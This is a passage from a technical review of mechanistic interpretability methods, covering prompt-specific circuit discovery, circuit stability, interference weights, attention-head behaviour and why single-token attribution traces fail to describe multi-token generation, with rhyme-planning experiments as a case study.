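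Most published circuits, including the indirect object circuit, describe how a model performs a task. An automated search for such a circuit scores every edge on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the top edges. Wu and Barez instead look for a query circuit, the set of edges behind the model's answer to one prompt.

Finding a circuit for a single prompt is harder than finding one for a whole task, because averaging over many prompts dilutes edges that score highly on one prompt by chance. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a task circuit recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance on indirect object prompts, while circuits that EAP-IG built for single prompts recovered less than half on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges to do better than random selection.

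The usual faithfulness score, the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a circuit recovers, is also erratic on single prompts, where that gap can be very small. On one marketing question, the right option's lead in probability over the average wrong option was −0.04 in the full model, −0.16 with the corrupted question and 0.10 in the circuit. The usual score is then 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2. Wu and Barez replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness:

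$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

A circuit that matches the model exactly scores 1. The circuit for the marketing question is 0.14 away from the model, which is more than the whole gap of 0.12, so it scores 0.

To choose edges, they use a method called best-of-N sampling:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the query.
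2. Score every edge with EAP-IG on the query and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original query and keep the one with the highest NDF.

On MMLU, circuits with 1.3 percent of the edges reached an average NDF of 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed about 52 percent of the edges to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores was no better than using the query alone.

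Some of this gain must come from selection. Each circuit only has to match one number, and the best of ten attempts will sometimes match it by luck. Wu and Barez give two pieces of evidence that luck doesn't explain all of it. For one indirect object prompt, they compared circuits of 500 edges from the query, its paraphrases and the whole task, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, zeroing the gender-related features in the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. A high score therefore reflects more than luck, but many of the circuit's edges could have been different.

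### How much a circuit depends on the data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks.

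| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 |
| New prompts from a similar source | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges when their index is 0.56, and 89 percent when it is 0.80. Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changes the circuit more than paraphrasing them. The averages aren't fully comparable, though, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one task, subject-verb agreement.

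Some of the variation comes from the model itself. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly, by patching it. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of noise.

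Changing the settings had the largest effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the search for the indirect object task found circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one edge, giving an index of 0.071. However, all the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. The result shows that poor circuits are unstable, and good ones might vary less. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

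Better estimates can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG treats each activation as if it moved in even steps, like the input. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step. If an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 10 in the second, with gradients of 5 and 1, EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 30. The new method gets 0 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 10. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new method's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the researchers resampled the data.

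### The same task in different words

Better estimates don't remove the differences between wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when they patched it on another.

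*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similar failures. It searched for circuits on 600 prompts of one variant of a task and tested them on 200 prompts of another. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. This happened on the indirect object task in all three models.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), an older paper, seems to conflict with this. It found that the original indirect object circuit carried over well to new prompt formats. New circuit searches on those formats found all the same components and added only edges from the extra tokens. Some of the formats repeat both names, so an algorithm that eliminates repeated names would have no name left to output. The components may therefore be more general than the algorithm researchers inferred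 from them.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how both findings could be true. For each head that attends to a token, the method finds the signals from earlier components needed to keep that attention above a threshold. This explains the attention, which ordinary attribution graphs leave unexplained. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual indirect object prompts formed two clusters, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by the wording of the sentence.

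The two GPT-2 clusters share a name mover head, but the head receives different signals in each. When the text introduces "Jack and Kelly" and Jack then gives something away, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which causes the name mover to attend to her name. When the recipient comes first, the head relies instead on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote the labels for these signals, and only 63 percent of the signals tested in GPT-2 passed a statistical check on their labels. Still, the claim that this head copies the recipient's name could be true of both formats even if an account of how it finds the recipient is true of only one.

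Overlap between circuits can also be misleading, because some components matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) built a circuit for each prompt from the top 10 percent of components, using 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks. With EAP-IG, the heads and MLPs that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 89 percent of each prompt's circuit. But much of what recurred was a common set of MLPs, and zeroing a task's recurring components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's.

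The pattern was reversed for individual neurons. Zeroing a task's own recurring neurons did 29 points more damage than zeroing another task's, but these neurons typically made up only 4 percent of each prompt's circuit. Preliminary results for sparse autoencoder features in one model were similar. The 4 percent share may be low partly because the circuits are large. Even the smallest setting, 1 percent, keeps more than 2,000 neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for verb agreement, so many of the neurons that change from prompt to prompt may be unimportant.

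### Weights that stay the same on every prompt

Reading the connections between features directly might avoid the need to compare traces. For two features at the same position, the direct connection is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, which is the same on every prompt. Researchers call these products virtual weights, or global weights. A complete table of them would describe how each feature directly affects every other feature on any input.

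A model has many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be at right angles. In 256 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$ in magnitude. Among the 17 million pairs between two sets of 4,096 vectors, a few will exceed 0.3 by chance. These accidental overlaps are interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. They can be as large as useful connections, which are probably a small minority of all possible pairs, so many or most of the large weights may be interference.

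Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central obstacle to moving from single examples to the whole model. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. On a single prompt, most features are inactive and contribute nothing, so most of the interference disappears.

Anthropic's researchers had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. One way to filter these out is to multiply each weight by a measure of co-activation:

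$$w_{s \to t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[a_s \cdot \mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\big]$$

The average is over many tokens, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0. A weight of 0.5 scores 0.01 if the two features are active together on 1 percent of tokens and the source's activation is 2 on each of those tokens.

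The filter makes the scores depend on the texts in the sample, so a connection that matters only in rare situations may disappear. It also misses cases where inhibition succeeds. When a familiar name switches off the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the target is inactive, so the filter doesn't count the weight responsible.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for better measures in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. With a transcoder in place of its MLP, they could write out all its virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in total. They scored weights on effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is how much the average loss rises without it. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to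 the logit of token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the token's probability. If a weight always adds 2 to a logit, its effectiveness is 0.5 when the token has a probability of one half, but only 0.002 when the probability is one in a thousand. A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

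The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, the effect is harmful but tiny. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down and puts "E" in second place. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

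Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights to read, many more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues also estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model. They suspect that a readable description of the whole model will need better units than these features and a better filter.

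### Heads that do more than one task

A head's behaviour on other text is easier to check. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text, and uses it on heads that earlier studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku had linked to particular tasks. By June 2026 the tool covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

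One attention head was known for helping to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On other text, it links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head probably does three unrelated jobs.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions turned out differently. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. The features differ between cases, but the head's key weights map several of them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this one general behaviour, although they examined only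 a few examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

A third head shows that a clear result on made-up prompts may not hold for ordinary text. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one city from somewhere else. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But many of the real texts on which the head is active don't clearly fit this pattern, and some aren't about places.

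### Labelling features with several prompts

The same problem affects the labels in an attribution graph. In the graph for Dallas, one feature is most active on the word "is", so it might just detect that word. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) checks such guesses with four or five related prompts written by a language model. The feature was active on "is", "the" and "as" across these prompts, always just before "capital", so its label became "say capital".

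Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, representing a relation, or promoting a word that is about to appear. Features with the same role and name form a group. In the Dallas graph, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, letting attention change in response. The controls were random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer.

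| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups also did better than features chosen for their influence in the graph, which succeeded on only 4.2 percent of the state pairs. When the target was Dallas, the labelled groups succeeded 40 times out of 49, about as often as groups made by hand, which succeeded 38 times. The controls matter because suppressing an answer is easy. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new one.

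These results support the labels well but are weaker evidence about the mechanism. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. Some combinations include features that directly promote the new answer, so a success doesn't show that the model went through the intermediate step, such as the state. They also built a new graph for each city, character, product or painting, and tested only two-step factual questions in English.

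### What a general claim requires

A researcher who wants to generalise from one prompt first has to say which other prompts the claim covers. A claim about how GPT-2 small finds indirect objects is broader than a claim about how it finds the recipient when the recipient is named second. The researcher should then keep the components and their proposed roles fixed while intervening on new prompts with different names, word orders and phrasings. Finding a new circuit for each prompt and observing that the circuits overlap is weaker evidence, particularly without a comparison to circuits for unrelated tasks.

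Testing only a few prompts also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If an intervention works on all 20 of 20 randomly chosen prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 prompts without a failure. The estimate applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample.

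Even when the same components matter across prompts, they may carry different information, as the name mover does. Swapping their outputs between two prompt formats would test this. If the components carry the same information in both formats, the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

The explanation should also predict where the behaviour stops. The feature pairs behind individual years suggested that the line-width head would link the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

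## Why a trace of one token does not describe generation

Even a claim that holds up on 300 prompts usually covers only the next token after each one. Sun (2025) notes in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability studies tasks with single-token answers. A chatbot's reply is longer, and the model runs again for every token. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the chat window hides this by showing the reply as one finished block. Each run starts from the tokens before it, and the program could have sampled different tokens.

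### Layers, positions and steps

People who describe traces often use words for time. They say that one feature activates before another, that information moves to the last token, or that the model settles on its answer late. Such words can refer to three different orders:

- Layer depth is the order of computation within one pass. Layer 12 reads what layer 11 wrote.
- Token position is the order of the text.
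- Generation step is the order of the passes that write the reply.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. In step 1, the model processes positions 1 to 10 in parallel, and the logits at position 10 give the first token of the reply. Step 2 processes only that token, at position 11, and gives the second. Position 3 comes before position 9 in the text, but the model processes both at the same time. In the reply, each step advances one position, so position and step are easy to confuse.

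*Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies how models prepare for text they have yet to write. In Gemma-3-27B, patching shows causal influence passing from the last word to the newline token around layer 30. This movement is across layers and positions rather than over time. Both tokens are already in the text, and the result doesn't show how the model's activity changes as it writes what comes next.

### What a temporal characterisation would contain

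A temporal characterisation of generation describes how a model's internal states change over generation steps, how long influences last, when the model shifts between modes of activity, and how these vary across the continuations it could write.

A researcher could find out how long an influence lasts by changing an activation at step $t$ and measuring the effect, $E(k)$, at each step $t+k$, starting with $k=0$. If $E(0)$ is 0.8 and the effect halves at every step, 0.025 is left after five steps. Another change with the same immediate effect might still have an effect of 0.7 by then. A researcher who measured only at step $t$ couldn't tell the two changes apart.

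Shifts in a model's likely final answer are easiest to see from its outputs. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took single answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had the model continue each one many times from every token. On one question, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. A trace of token 34 might help explain why the model wrote it, but a researcher would first have to know to trace that token.

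Ugail and Howard (2026) object in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* that current methods mostly analyse static snapshots or local causal relationships. Five reasons support this objection for traces of a single token.

### The argument in five premises

A trace targets the logits at one position. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to the nodes that contribute most to the output at that position. Pruning therefore removes any feature that affects only later parts of the reply and not the next token, even if the feature is highly active.

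The graph treats tokens that the model has already generated as given input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about World War II, its reply was "Answer: (B)", and the graph explains the "B". It represents the earlier tokens of the reply by their embeddings, just as it represents the question. The graph would be the same if a researcher had typed those tokens, because the activations depend only on which tokens are there. A trace of the "B" therefore can't show why the model wrote the earlier tokens, or whether it would write them again.

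Attribution graphs also freeze attention, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. In a long reply, this also limits what they can explain about how long a token's influence lasts, because whether a token still matters 500 tokens later depends largely on whether later heads attend to it. Activation patching doesn't freeze attention, so attention can change in response to the patch.

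An edge has a direction and a strength, but no duration or rate. For example, a feature at position 4 might have an edge with a weight of 3 to another at position 9. That edge spans five positions in the text, but it doesn't show whether the earlier feature had the same influence at positions 5 to 8, or whether any of that influence would remain at position 50.

Finally, a trace covers one continuation of a prompt, though sampling can produce many. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, chose 61 prompts that tend to make models state falsehoods and had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complete each one 20 times. On 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were false. The logits for the first token were identical in every run on the same prompt, so a trace of that prediction is the same for right and wrong replies.

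*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It argues that one sampled chain is not enough evidence about causes, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. It contrasts these models with other language models, whose computation it describes as a deterministic path through a single pass. That description is accurate for the next token, but any model that samples a reply of several hundred tokens has the same problem, with or without a chain of thought.

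A trace of one token does not determine the rest of generation, because two models can share that trace and still generate different text. Some models use one table of vectors to read tokens and another to score them. If we change only the vector for reading "however" in such a model, every activation and logit stays the same on a prompt without that word. Any trace of the first reply token also stays the same, even a perfect one that explains attention. But once the model writes "however", it reads the changed vector, and the rest of its reply may differ.

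### A patch that works through the first token

In an invented example, a patch raises the chance that a reply begins with token A from 0.5 to 0.6 and has no other effect. The final answer has a 0.9 chance of being right if the reply begins with A and a 0.3 chance otherwise.

How much the patch improves the answer depends on whether the tokens after the intervention are fixed or resampled. If they are fixed, the researcher keeps the tokens of a recorded reply and measures how the patch changes the probability of the right answer at the end. If they are resampled, the model generates those tokens again.

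| Tokens after the patch | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, beginning with A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, beginning with another token | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Resampled | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The figures in the last row are

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

If $q$ is the chance of A without the patch, $q'$ the chance with it, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the accuracy after A and after other tokens, the effect is

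$$(q' - q)(r_A - r_B) = 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$$

A trace of the first token can help explain the 0.1. The 0.6 depends on how the model continues from two different texts, and the trace covers neither continuation. Bigelow and colleagues use the same kind of sum. For the token at position $t$, they compute

$$o_t = \sum_{w} p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when that token is $w$.

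A real patch usually leaves altered keys and values in the cache as well. If these change the two accuracies to $r'_A$ and $r'_B$, the total effect is

$$(q' - q)(r_A - r_B) + q'(r'_A - r_A) + (1 - q')(r'_B - r_B)$$

When the recorded reply begins with A, the fixed-text test measures only $r'_A - r_A$. Suppose the altered cache lowers accuracy by 0.02 after either kind of token. The patch then looks harmful in the fixed-text test, even though accuracy on resampled replies rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

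### Choosing between fixed and resampled text

Sun writes out both options for a reply of two tokens, $t_1$ and $t_2$, after a prompt $p$. Let $P$ be the model's distribution and $P^{do}$ its distribution after the intervention. Next-token patching assumes that the model has already produced the expected first token, $t_1^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1 \mid p) \,\|\, P^{do}(t_1 \mid p)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_2 \mid p, t_1^*) \,\|\, P^{do}(t_2 \mid p, t_1^*)\big)$$

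Joint-token patching replaces the second term with an average over the first tokens that the undisturbed model might produce:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1 \mid p) \,\|\, P^{do}(t_1 \mid p)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_2 \mid p, t_1) \,\|\, P^{do}(t_2 \mid p, t_1)\big)\Big]$$

The number of possible texts multiplies with every token, so this average soon requires too much computation to calculate exactly. Sun's experiments on addition use next-token patching.

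Even the joint version doesn't measure whether the answer improves. In the invented example, let $t_2$ be the final answer and let A have a single alternative. Then only the first term is above zero, at about 0.02. It would have the same value if both first tokens led to the right answer equally often, in which case the patch would have no effect on accuracy. To find out whether a change of wording affects accuracy, researchers have to check the final answers.

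Analyzing a fixed text is also useful when a user wants to know why a particular chain of thought contains a certain step. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish what they call local causality, the dependence of one part of a given text on earlier parts, from a model's internal mechanisms and from effects on the distribution of possible texts. They measure local causality by removing one unit of the text at a time, such as a sentence, and computing how the log probability of every later unit changes.

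Analyzing a fixed text also takes much less compute than resampling. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled 100 continuations from each sentence in chains of thought that averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If a continuation is on average half as long as the chain, resampling generates about 30 million tokens per chain. Removing each of the 144 sentences in turn takes only 144 passes over a fixed text.

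Resampling is even harder when the effect is small. In the invented example, 100 replies with the patch and 100 without it give a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the effect. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect requires about 1,000 of each. Branching at the first token needs fewer samples. The logits give the first-token probabilities, 0.5 and 0.6, exactly, so only the accuracy after each token needs sampling, and 100 replies from each branch estimate the effect to within about 0.01. This estimate is valid only if the patch acts entirely through the first token.

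The two kinds of test can rank causes very differently. Bogdan and colleagues also kept the chain of thought fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. They regard this change as the sentence's direct effect on the later one, and the result of resampling as its total effect. Over 20 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different things, but it is too low for one measure to replace the other.

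A fixed reply can also make an influence easier to follow, because the two runs stay aligned token by token. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used this alignment to patch activations between two versions of a prompt at matching places in the response. Patching the selected tokens recovered 16 percent of the change in the output distributions in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19 percent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These figures apply only to the recorded responses, and resampling would be needed to test whether the patched models would write something different.

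Unlike fixed text, resampling lets a model write a removed sentence again a little later, as Macar and colleagues note. When this happens, the measured effect is small even if the answer depends on what the sentence says, much as backup heads can hide the importance of the name movers.

### One pass over the finished text

A serious objection is that a trace of one token can already cover the whole of generation. The causal mask prevents later text from changing what the model computed at earlier positions, and *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this for the stored keys and values by induction over the layers. A single pass over the prompt and the finished reply therefore contains every state the model went through while writing the reply. The edges of an attribution graph can start at any earlier position, so a graph for the last token of a 200-token reply could lead back to a feature at the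 fifth token.

In practice the match isn't exact, because computers round numbers and the two procedures add them up in different orders. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) treats the differences as negligible. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that they can change the text in 16-bit arithmetic. Three models answered school maths problems with and without a cache, and the two versions of the text always diverged, even when the program always took the most probable token. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed. The objection still holds, because a pass over a finished reply takes the tokens as given, so a rounding difference can't change the text. But it applies only to unpatched runs, because after a patch the text no longer determines the cache.

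The objection is right that a graph for a late token can trace it to something the model computed much earlier in the reply, although the graph misses some of these dependencies because it holds attention patterns fixed. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which part of a reply a number came from.

A later pass over the finished text leaves out the choice of each token. During generation, the token at position 6 is chosen using the logits at position 5. In the later pass, that token is an input embedding with no incoming edges.

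The missing link matters most for the last layers. An activation can reach later positions through attention only at layers above its own, and no attention layer follows the last MLP. That MLP's output at position 5 can therefore affect the rest of the reply only by changing which token comes next, and its influence in the graph for any later token is exactly zero. A feature there might have caused the model to write "not", reversing the meaning of everything that followed, but it would not appear in any later token's graph.

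In the invented example, a graph for the final answer might correctly trace it to A but would give no weight to an activation that affected the answer only by making A more likely. A researcher could also build a graph for A and join the two, but the joined graph would still lack the 0.3, which can come only from replies that begin differently.

The causal graph can also include the random choices. McGrath and colleagues note that networks with random elements fit the same framework if one adds a node for each source of noise. For a language model, this would mean adding a node for the random draw at every step. The graph would then be complete, but changing one early node could change every later token, and the researcher would have to run the model again to find out how.

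A researcher could study the dynamics of one reply by reading the pass's activations at one position after another. An attribution graph doesn't show this full sequence, because pruning keeps only what mattered to one target. A feature that was active for a hundred tokens might appear at only the two positions that influenced the target. Even the full pass doesn't show how long a disturbance would last, whether changing several steps in a row would do more than changing one (as Akarlar found when trying to correct false answers), or what the model's activity would have been in other replies.

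### Which limits belong to the methods

Some of these limits come from the usual choice of a single token as the target, which neither patching nor gradients require. A researcher can instead trace the log probability of a whole sentence, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Wei and colleagues use the same quantity, divided by the number of tokens, when they remove parts of a text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimates an intervention's effect at each output position and adds up the effects. For refusal, the measure would be the probability of tokens such as "cannot" and "won't". Researchers could also build an attribution graph for every token of a reply, but a 300-token reply would mean 300 graphs to read.

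These broader targets show how an influence spreads through a given text, but they still hold the text fixed. Gradients measure the effect of small, continuous changes, and switching from one token to another is neither small nor continuous, so an ordinary backward pass can't follow the choice of a token. Gradient-based methods, including attribution graphs, have this limit even with a longer target. Reinforcement learning developers get around it by averaging over many sampled texts, which is another form of resampling.

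Activation patching can be used to study whole replies. After a patch, a researcher can let the model continue writing, sample many replies, and compare them with replies from unpatched runs. Most patching studies stop at one token because this takes little compute and two logits are easy to compare. Studying whole replies requires an outcome that can apply to any reply, such as whether the final answer is right or whether the model refused.

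## Causal tests across many generated tokens

When a model adds two eight-digit numbers, the answer can have nine digits, and a trace of the first digit doesn't cover the others. Researchers have tried several ways to test more than one token. Some score every token of a recorded answer. Others change something inside the model and let it write a new line of verse, or rewrite a sentence of its reasoning without changing the model itself.

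### Patching a whole answer

Sun's next-token patching extends to longer answers by adding up the effect at every step, always with the correct earlier tokens in place. It therefore misses errors that build on one another. If a patch makes the model write a wrong first digit, the method still measures the effect on the second digit as if the first were correct. Joint-token patching includes other first digits but weights them by how often the undisturbed model writes them. If the patched model starts with a certain wrong digit 60 percent of the time and the undisturbed model does so 1 percent of the time, whatever the patched model writes after that digit gets a weight of only 0.01.

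Sun used the next-token version on Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number and therefore 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, EAP-IG estimated how much every edge in the model matters. Sun kept all these scores, $c_s$, instead of cutting the list off to get a circuit, and compared them between combinations $s$ and $s'$ by rank correlation, $\rho$. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation is high enough:

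$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Linking all combinations that correlated at 0.6 or more gave roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, although a model that understood addition could swap the two numbers. Gemma was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percent. This suggests that the grouping and the accuracy may be related, but Sun didn't alter the edges to test whether accuracy would change.

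Open-ended replies have no obvious corrupted prompt, so Sun replaced the reply with padding tokens and patched activations from that run into a run on the real reply. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and their edge scores agreed more closely across five random parts of the data when the models reasoned step by step. I would not read much into this agreement, because all five parts contain the same task. The comparison measures how noisy the scores are, and a longer reply gives more tokens to average over.

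### Where Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme

A rhyme limits which words a writer can use several tokens later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers built an attribution graph for the final word of the second line, keeping the rest of the line as the model had written it. The graph led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the final word.

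To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".

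After each change, they had the model rewrite the whole second line, with 500 samples per experiment. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For instance, Haiku normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

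This is a real test over several tokens, since the model was free to choose every word between the newline and the end of the line. It shows that the features can control the ending, even when that breaks the rhyme. Suppressing them is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on them. The 70 percent figure counts only last words, and the only evidence that the rest of the line leads up to them is examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder has no features for some of the words.

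### Planning in open models

*Where's the Plan?* looked for the same behaviour in open models without using transcoders. The researchers ran the model on two first lines with different rhymes, copied the residual stream from one run into the other at a single layer and position, and let it write the second line. The rhyming word came, on average, about eight tokens after the newline. They drew 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts.

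In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63 percent of samples (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the rhyme word worked well. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline in all three models, so Qwen and Llama had the information at that position but didn't use it from there.

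Five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the newline in Gemma. Patching the three that attend most strongly to the rhyme word had almost no effect, but patching all five switched the rhyme 46 percent of the time. Path patching, which isolated the route from the rhyme word through these heads, raised the rate to 57 percent. That is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream.

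Switching a rhyme is not by itself evidence that a model prepares for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later than the next token (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that allow that word or concept to fit (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature active at "Texas" might well cause the last word, but it would meet the second condition only if it also helped to produce "is".

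Their simplest test needs only one step of preparation. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tried such prompts on five Qwen-3 models:

- The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a".
- Those with 4 and 8 billion got "an" right more often as size increased.
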